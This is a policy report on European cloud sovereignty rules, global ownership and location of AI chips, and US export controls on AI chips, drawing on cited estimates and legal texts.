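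On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he was asked under oath to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Any American provider would have had to give much the same answer. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* notes that the witnesses also said Microsoft would challenge American demands for European data.

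### Four levels of assurance

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for each level. A service must also meet the criteria for every level below its own.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Company in the EU; equipment and data too, unless the buyer asks otherwise | Staff and technical support also in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2, with no exceptions for sensitive data |
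| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the country | Forbidden |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens available if the buyer needs them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed, with code audits and a plan to replace it | As level 2 | Allowed only if no foreign party controls its development |
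| Who checks | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

Level 1's only rule about foreign law requires a foreign-controlled provider to show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. The rule seems aimed at China, which has required companies to report such flaws within 48 hours since 2021.

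American providers face their first serious obstacle at level 2. A foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign governments from obtaining customer data or disrupting the service, and must not be obliged to apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. Auditors should ask for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. Carniaux's answer suggests that Microsoft's ordinary service would fail. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* predicts that American companies' special European clouds will reach level 2, or possibly level 3. That looks optimistic, because some American sanctions bind foreign subsidiaries directly and a company cannot avoid them by contract. But the list of evidence is only indicative, so a lenient auditor might accept less.

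At level 3, the Commission could make an exception for providers from approved countries. To be approved, a country would need an EU decision that its data protection is adequate and a market open to European cloud services. It also could not have the power to make providers cut off customers or apply sanctions that Europe does not accept. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the CLOUD Act makes level 3 difficult for American companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, which the Commission consulted, are more likely candidates. But a strict reading of the sanctions condition could exclude almost any country with its own sanctions policy.

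No level requires customers to hold their own encryption keys. Auditors would count "cryptographic materials" among the assets that must be in the EU, but storing a key in Frankfurt does little to protect the data if an American company can use the key. In practice, a foreign-controlled provider might still need customer-held keys to prove that it cannot read the data.

The criteria also leave out hardware and AI models. Remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but the system and its model do not, so a level 4 cloud could apparently offer an American model. Nine days after the Commission published its proposal, the American order on Anthropic's models took Claude Fable 5 offline, and a certified cloud would not have kept it available.

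### Which buyers the law would bind

Within a year of the law taking effect, every member state and EU institution would have to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as health, energy, defence and policing. They would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule their choice. All other public bodies would need level 1. A town library could keep its catalogue on a level 1 service, while a hospital might need level 2 or 3 for patient records. Mondaq reports a Commission estimate that only 1% of public services need level 4.

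A public body whose current service does not meet the requirement would have at most 12 months to move. One large customer in the British cloud inquiry expected to need the full 12 months. A buyer could be exempt if no suitable recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The proposal does not define "disproportionate", so the last exemption could be narrow or very wide.

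Private companies in critical sectors could assess their own needs voluntarily, although the Commission could later make this compulsory. On 11 November two members of the European Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report that would instead require these companies to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The draft would also replace national choices about sectors and levels with a common list.

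Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) stresses that the draft report is not yet Parliament's position. Member states must also agree to the law. Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. If the law is adopted then, the proposal's deadlines would give some public bodies until about the end of 2029 to move.

### The certification dispute and SecNumCloud

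The EU first tried to deal with foreign control through cybersecurity certification. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began drafting a scheme for cloud services (EUCS) several years before the current proposal. Some drafts would have reserved the highest certificate for providers protected from foreign law. Governments disagreed over this requirement, a 2024 draft dropped it, and the EU has still not adopted the scheme. The Commission now wants EUCS to cover security and the assurance levels to cover foreign control. Until EUCS exists, providers seeking levels 2 to 4 could use national certificates.

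France created its own qualification for cloud providers, SecNumCloud, without waiting for the EU. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards it, and the government told the French National Assembly that qualified providers must not be subject to the extraterritorial laws of countries outside the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of a provider's capital and votes, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Because the rules do not forbid American software, French companies could build services on technology from Google and Microsoft.

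The Commission then developed a scoring system for its own purchases and presented it in October 2025. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains how the system works. Officials judge a service against eight objectives, including legal exposure, control of data, supply chain and technology. Each objective gets a level from SEAL-0, meaning exclusive foreign control, to SEAL-4, meaning complete EU control. The lowest of the eight becomes the overall level, so a provider can't make up for weak legal protection with excellent data security. A separate weighted score ranks only the bids that reach the buyer's minimum level.

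The assessment used 43 questions, 19 of which applied to every technical layer to catch hidden foreign dependence among a supplier's own suppliers. SEAL-2 also required customers to control their encryption, a stronger rule on keys than any in the proposed law.

### The tender of up to €180 million

The scoring system had its first test in a tender for EU institutions and agencies, which can spend up to €180 million over six years. In April 2026 the Commission chose four groups, all of which had to reach at least SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) gives their results:

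| Winner | Partners or owner | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud and CleverCloud | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | Schwarz Group | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | Iliad Group | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

The contract is worth at most €30 million a year on average, a tiny part of the European cloud market. The result is more useful as evidence that European companies can meet the Commission's technical requirements without an American partner, at least for this contract. No bidder reached SEAL-4, and the Commission concedes in its guidance that this level is not realistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

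The Proximus group drew the most attention because it includes S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence and technology company Thales and Google Cloud. S3NS runs Google's software, but only EU companies operate the service. At SEAL-2, the Commission accepts "indirect control" by companies outside the EU as long as EU law applies and the customer controls its data. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) presents the award as a sign that foreign technology can count as sovereign if its governance is strict enough.

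The separation keeps Google away from the running service. If S3NS holds the data and Google's staff cannot log in, Google has nothing to hand over in response to an American order. Google also could not switch off a customer remotely, assuming that S3NS has found and blocked every way to do so. This is hard to ensure because the software is too large for anyone to read line by line and Google keeps changing it.

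S3NS still depends on Google for updates. The Commission claimed in its announcement that the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party". In its guidance, it says more cautiously that a SEAL-2 service would continue after losing access to the underlying technology but would no longer receive updates or security patches. Customers might notice little for a few weeks, but over months newly discovered flaws would make the cloud easier to attack, and S3NS would have to repair code that Google wrote or move its customers elsewhere.

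The same design might do better under the proposed law. According to a note in the annexes, joint ventures between EU and foreign companies "can qualify for this level", and the context suggests level 3. But auditors would also have to ask whether a very long supply agreement, combined with a structural link such as a shareholding, gives a foreign company as much control as ownership would, a question that applies to Google's position in S3NS. The design could not reach level 4 as long as Google controls how the software develops.

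### Three designs and three threats

The main types of sovereign cloud protect against different things.

| Design | American demand for data | Order to cut off a customer | Loss of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of an American provider, such as the AWS European Sovereign Cloud | The parent may have to produce whatever it can reach; customer-held keys protect stored data | The subsidiary may have to obey, or break American law | The parent writes the software, so the service starts to age |
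| American software run by a European company, such as S3NS | The software supplier should have no data to produce | The operator can continue without the supplier | The service runs on without patches |
| European provider with its own software, such as Scaleway | Possible if the provider has business in the United States | Possible for the same reason | It can still update its own software, but not foreign chips' built-in code |

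An American provider can better protect its subsidiary with European directors, separate staff and a copy of the source code. These measures make a quiet intervention harder and could give customers time to leave, but they do not change who owns the company. The European Commission argues that the tailored services American providers have launched so far do not solve the core problem of foreign law.

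European ownership does not guarantee protection from foreign data orders either. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian business, to produce customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia. American courts could use similar reasoning to order a European provider to produce data. To reduce this risk, the proposed law would require providers at levels 2 to 4 to separate their foreign subsidiaries from the systems and staff that serve EU customers. That would stop a subsidiary from retrieving the data, but a foreign judge could still pressure the parent company by threatening the subsidiary with fines.

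An American ban on chip exports would affect European cloud providers more slowly. Installed processors normally keep working, so a provider would withstand the ban for a while, but it would need replacements for broken equipment and more chips when demand grew. AI services would be the most vulnerable because their customers want the newest processors.

For email and ordinary records, a fully European provider gives the best protection against all three threats. A public body that cannot do without a particular American tool would be safer with licensed software than with a subsidiary, if it has tested a replacement. The proposed law would require such tests, including a switchover plan.

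### Cost, missing features and trade

The most immediate objection is the cost of moving, for which there are few measured results. One of the clearest comes from the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, though it replaced office software and not a whole cloud. By the end of 2025, it had moved about 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration from Microsoft Office to the free LibreOffice. The state government put the saving in licence fees at more than €15 million, against a one-off investment of €9 million planned for 2026. If the saving recurs each year, it would cover the investment in about seven months. This calculation excludes the time employees lose while learning the new programs, and an opposition politician said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with them.

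A body that has built its own applications on AWS would pay much more to rewrite them. It could claim the exemption for disproportionate cost, but if many bodies did so, the law would leave the largest dependencies in place. The Commission could reduce this risk by publishing a threshold, such as a maximum price difference over the life of a contract.

Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* raises the concern that the law could push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. The tender only partly answers this concern. The Commission rated all four winners' technical quality as high, paying particular attention to ready-made developer tools, but it was not buying capacity to train frontier models. Public bodies could buy an unrecognised service if they found no reasonable alternative, but not if they had ruled out the alternatives themselves by writing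 a tender so narrowly that only one American product fits.

Trade partners object to the effect on their companies. The European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement generally requires members to open the public contracts it covers to one another's suppliers. The Commission relies on the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public order.

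The EU's case is strongest for defence and police systems, and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court are a concrete example of the danger. The case is weaker for routine services, but the proposal requires only level 1 for those, which an American-owned company can reach. Even if the EU had a good legal defence, the United States could still retaliate with tariffs, and the EU would have to weigh that risk before excluding American providers from a large share of public contracts.

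### Whether the criteria are strict enough

Supporters of European technology have the opposite complaint. *Buy European* (2025), from the industry campaign EuroStack, would define a European provider by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, who its majority owners are and how well it is insulated from foreign law. This test would exclude subsidiaries of American companies, however well they separated their operations. It would be simpler to apply than level 2, which requires an auditor to judge whether internal barriers would hold against a hypothetical order.

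But a buyer can learn little from a provider's ownership about whether its software updates could be cut off. A European company with no American shareholders could still run entirely on licensed American software and lose its security patches overnight. Level 3 has the same weakness, although it requires a plan for replacing the software. Only level 4 deals with the problem directly, and few public services would need it.

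Solier and van Lanschot are more worried about inconsistent enforcement, which they say could lead to "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". A provider would apply for recognition in the country of its main establishment, and only that country would enforce the rules against it. Ireland, where Microsoft and Google have their European headquarters, would have an economic reason to be accommodating. Providers would also choose and pay their auditors.

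The proposal has some defences against this. Other member states would have 60 days to object to a recognition at levels 2 to 4, and the Commission could settle any dispute with a binding decision. Auditors could not charge fees that depend on the result. At level 1, however, a small provider's own declaration would be valid throughout the EU without any authority checking it first. The draft report calls for common standards and accredited auditors, which would make the labels more comparable but could raise the price of certification for the small European providers that the law is meant to help.

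## Counting who owns, hosts and uses AI chips

A European cloud that met the strictest level of the EU's proposed test would still run on foreign chips. Nobody keeps a public register of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates who owns them from company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records. It estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%. These shares describe only ownership. A chip may be in a different country from its owner, and another company may be using it.

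### From sales figures to H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

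The estimate begins with sales. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, track the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Dividing revenue by average price gives a rough number of chips. Epoch AI then credits Google and Amazon with the chips they designed, and Chinese customers with Huawei's. Nvidia is harder because it has many customers and rarely names them. For Microsoft, the calculation runs as follows:

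1. Financial analysts put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue at about 19% through 2024.
2. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia. Its share of data-centre sales was therefore about 21%.
3. The largest customers pay perhaps 5–10% less than others, so each dollar buys them 3–6% more chips than the average dollar does. The estimate goes up by that amount.
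4. Microsoft's reported capital spending serves as a check on whether it could have bought so much.

A computer model repeats such calculations with many plausible inputs to produce a median estimate and a range. Some companies disclose enough for a more direct method. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Combined with this ratio, its later power figures gave a good estimate of how many chips it had bought since.

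The count starts in 2022, or 2023 for Google's chips, so it leaves out most older chips. That hardly affects the total, because it roughly tripled in 2025. Installation delays matter more. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running.

Smuggling mainly affects the estimate of China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The world total already includes those chips, under unnamed buyers. Counting them as Chinese would raise China's share from about 5% to 8–9% using the middle estimate, or to about 13% using the highest.

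### The largest owners

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle below come from Epoch AI's data as reposted on longform.social. The shares assume a world total of 20 million.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
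| Chinese companies together, without smuggled chips | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 3% |
| All others | About 3.3 million | 17% |

The top five had 71% between them, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google leads because it designs its own chips, which make up about three-quarters of its total.

Google's share has become harder to estimate since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. But Broadcom had also planned to sell TPUs directly to other customers, including Anthropic, so crediting every new TPU to Google would overstate its share.

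### Where the chips are

In May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing performance of the leading AI clusters that researchers could identify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found nearly the same US share a month earlier, with China second at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese figures in such data are lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

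A release from October 2026 uses customs records instead, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the same release in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter. China's share nearly doubles, to 18%, when counting chips instead of performance, because its chips were slower on average.

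Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the 10% of compute located in China and the 5% that Chinese companies own on paper. Customs data can reveal some of this smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Payden & Rygel's *Data Center Deluge* (2026), a weekly note from an investment firm, gave a much higher American share, 93%, in July 2026. GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* reprinted it. Neither text names a dataset. Payden & Rygel's *Share of global AI compute by country* (2025) had put the share at 72% the previous September. For the share to rise from 72% to 93%, American capacity would have had to grow more than fivefold even if the rest of the world added nothing. The July note says only that American capacity "more than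 tripled", and compute worldwide grew about 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

The two percentages must therefore measure different things. The firm may have switched to a list of very large sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes one such list, also by Epoch AI, with just over 60 sites that hold about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three of the top 60 are in China. Whatever its origin, the 93% figure is not a usable estimate of the American share of all AI compute.

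The American share is far lower if the count includes ordinary data centres, such as those that store email and run websites. The research firm Rystad Energy, cited by Axios (2026), put it at 42% of installed capacity in 2025, twice China's.

### Hosting, owning and supplying

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford study "compute sovereignty" by asking whether a country has AI data centres on its territory, whether domestic companies own them, and whether domestic companies supply the chips. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian report on the Oxford research, says that only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI, and only 24 have chips suited to training advanced models. American companies supply over 95% of the chips, and China is the only other country with its own maker. The research covers cloud services, so it can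 miss clusters that companies build for themselves.

In the Osaka booking, Ireland hosts the data centre near Dublin, but an American company owns it and American companies probably designed its chips. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. By contrast, a French group owns Scaleway, one of the winners of the EU's cloud tender, but France has no maker of advanced AI chips. China can host and own data centres and supply their chips, but with lower performance. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's own chips and has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

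Nvidia profits from governments' wish for independence. It uses the label "sovereign AI" for projects that build up other countries' capacity, and Epoch AI notes that these brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mostly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Such projects make a country less dependent on American cloud companies, but it still needs an American company for replacement and additional chips.

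### Who uses the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much chip capacity five leading developers used for research, training and running their models. The last column shows each middle estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

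| Developer, December 2025 | Middle estimate | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips and gets a similar result from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. The figure for DeepMind depends on a guess about how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as advertising.

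Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at 10–15%, depending on how long installation takes, and the combined share of all five developers at probably less than half. Much of the rest is used to select posts and advertisements on social media or to run smaller companies' models. The developers' share may rise, since OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after about two and a half years.

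Ownership and location data also miss Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026. TikTok's parent company ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses these rented chips without something like the customer checks the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized.

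### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding up the results. The total is 10,000 if one participant has everything and 100 if a hundred participants have equal shares. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its total is above 1,800.

The five largest owners of AI chips contribute 25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5², or about 1,228, to the index. CoreWeave and xAI add 26. The remaining 22% adds almost nothing if it belongs to many small owners, and at most 93 if no remaining owner is larger than CoreWeave. The index is therefore between about 1,250 and 1,350. The table shows the results of the same method for other measures.

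| Measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by compute used | OpenAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10% | 320–970 |
| Companies, by chips owned | Google 25%, Microsoft 17% | 1,250–1,350 |
| Host countries, all data centres | United States 42%, China 21% | 2,200–2,900 |
| Chip designers, by compute sold | Nvidia 65%, Google 19% | 4,600–4,850 |
| Host countries, AI compute supplied since 2022 | United States 72%, China 10% | 5,300–5,450 |
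| Owners' home countries | United States at least 78%, China 5% | At least 6,100 |
| Chip suppliers' home countries | United States over 95% | Over 9,000 |

Ownership looks only moderately concentrated by the standards of competition law, because a customer can choose among several large cloud companies. But most of those companies answer to the same government, so a country worried about sanctions should group them by country, which gives an index of at least 6,100. This grouping assumes that the government could make all its companies act together, but the order against Anthropic's two models showed this for only one company. The American share of chip design also doesn't reflect how much the United States depends on Taiwan for packaging. An index based on where companies package advanced AI chips would also be close to 10,000, with Taiwan in first place.

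### What a large share is worth

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but an agent working through a long task also needs fast memory and fast links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster in the year to mid-2026 than its 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provided half of the peak compute but about 73% of the capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Companies with the newest chips may therefore be further ahead in running agents than their share of H100-equivalents suggests. However, these capacities are calculated, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the newest Blackwell chips reached only about half of their calculated capacity.

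A lead in chips loses value as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Distillation of American models cuts that lead to about six and a half months. The first estimate implies that a follower's chips and methods together improve about 13-fold a year. This rough calculation suggests that owning most of the chips can delay others more easily than it can exclude them.

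Efficiency gains help less at large scale. A bank can run an open-weight model on a few machines, but a country that wanted to run millions of agents at once would need a great many chips, however efficient each agent became. The largest chip owners would benefit from the same gains and could run even more agents.

Chip owners also depend on the companies that rent from them. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that OpenAI and Anthropic provided about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 25% of Azure's. Google competes with both developers but would lose substantial revenue by cutting them off. A government that orders a cut-off doesn't lose that revenue itself. The shares by country are therefore a better guide to the risk of sanctions, while the shares by company are a better guide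 to prices and contract terms.

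## American limits on which countries may buy AI chips

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and had no general replacement until November 2026. The department then formally repealed the rule and issued a narrower one, which also restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

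### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule required a licence or a formal exemption to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but the terms differed greatly by destination. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, names 18 favoured destinations besides the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from those places could install unlimited chips there after certifying that they would not pass them on without permission. For China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other destinations, the Commerce Department would normally refuse a licence. All other countries, including India, Poland, Brazil and Yemen, received a quota.

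The limits depended on where a buyer's ultimate parent company was based as well as where the chips went, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the ban by opening a subsidiary in Germany.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the quotas as an admission that American officials could not police every data centre. The quotas would leave fewer spare chips in circulation, so fewer could end up in China. CSIS also thinks the rule aimed to keep countries with quotas at least a generation behind the most advanced AI.

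Each quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. It converts into Nvidia H100 chips as follows:

1. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes.
2. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.
3. Dividing 790,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 49,900 chips.

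CSIS reaches almost the same number and estimates the cost at roughly $1.25 billion. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, one quota was about 0.25% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about 100 times the quota. Every country in the group had the same quota, so India could buy no more than Luxembourg. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a government could double its quota by reaching an agreement with the United States.

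The problem with the quota was that it stayed fixed while the rest of the world's compute grew, roughly tripling in 2025 alone. CSIS warns that the quota would shrink to about 13,200 chips if a country bought Nvidia's newer GB300s, but this overstates the loss, because those chips would do as much arithmetic as 49,900 H100s.

### Approved operators and the advantage for American companies

A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's quota. Larger buyers could apply to become approved data-centre operators. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that these operators' chips were also outside the quota.

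Companies from favoured countries needed only one approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, while companies from countries with a quota needed a separate approval for each country and could install up to about 320,000 H100s in each by 2027. Approved operators had to meet American security standards, report their chips twice a year, let officials inspect their records and stop relying on advanced Chinese chips.

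The rule also limited how much of its AI compute an approved American company could place abroad. At least half had to stay in the United States, and no more than a quarter could be outside the favoured countries. No single country outside that group could have more than 7% of the company's compute.

Amazon owned about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under these limits, it could have put 175,000 of them in Brazil, three and a half times the quota for the whole country. A Brazilian company without its own approval would have had to share that quota with every other local buyer, so many Brazilian firms would have found it easier to rent from Amazon than to buy chips.

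### Who supported the rule and why it was withdrawn

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rule would protect advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic called the rule essential to competing with China and stopping smuggling, and wanted the Trump administration to strengthen it. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

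Several governments had reason to feel slighted. Poland and the Baltic states received quotas even though they are NATO allies. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. *Computational Resource Control*, from IDSA in New Delhi, observed that countries in India's position would have to align with American export policy to get more compute. But some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because they had previously needed a licence for any purchase.

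BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The diplomatic argument was stronger than the one about innovation, because most American companies could have continued much as before. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was there or in the favoured countries. Oracle was an exception, because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

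### Deals with the Gulf and a programme for American exports

The administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. Trump visited the Gulf the week he dropped the rule, and American chip makers announced large sales there. Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule* reports that Nvidia would send 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and that AMD announced a $10 billion collaboration with Humain. American officials were also considering sales of hundreds of thousands of chips to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted safeguards in place before any such sale because of G42's past links with Huawei.

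In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. By CSIS's conversion, that is more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule had offered a whole country, although the rule would also have let an approved operator buy more eventually.

These deals came with American conditions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if an "approved American data centre operator" ran them and the cloud service was also American, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Such a policy would spread data centres around the world but leave American companies in control of them.

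A month later, Trump ordered the department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but they must still comply with export controls. A foreign government that buys a package gets a working system sooner than if it assembled its own, but it depends on American suppliers for every part.

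### Sales to China

While the administration was courting the Gulf, it relaxed its policy on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the change covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but has more memory. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they go to China. Because the chips must enter the country for testing, a new 25% tariff on chips imported for customers abroad gives the US government a share of each sale.

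The terms in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the American think tank IAPS, estimates that this would allow about 890,000 chips and warns that they would seriously strengthen Chinese AI. Chinese companies owned just over one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so sales on that scale would have almost doubled their total. But the 890,000 figure is only a ceiling, and the government had approved only limited shipments by November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

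### The position in December 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It removes the country groups, the quotas and the control on model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Commerce would therefore need to make another rule to revive that control against a company like Anthropic. About 45 countries now need licences for advanced chips whoever the buyer is, though some have exemptions, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The five countries added are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

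| Buyer of advanced chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence based on the country alone |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, decided case by case |
| American company in Malaysia | No licence based on the country alone, if the supplier reports monthly |
| Emirati company in the Emirates | Licence, normally granted; none if the buyer and all users are on an approved list |
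| Chinese company, chips up to the H200's level | Licence, decided case by case under the January conditions |
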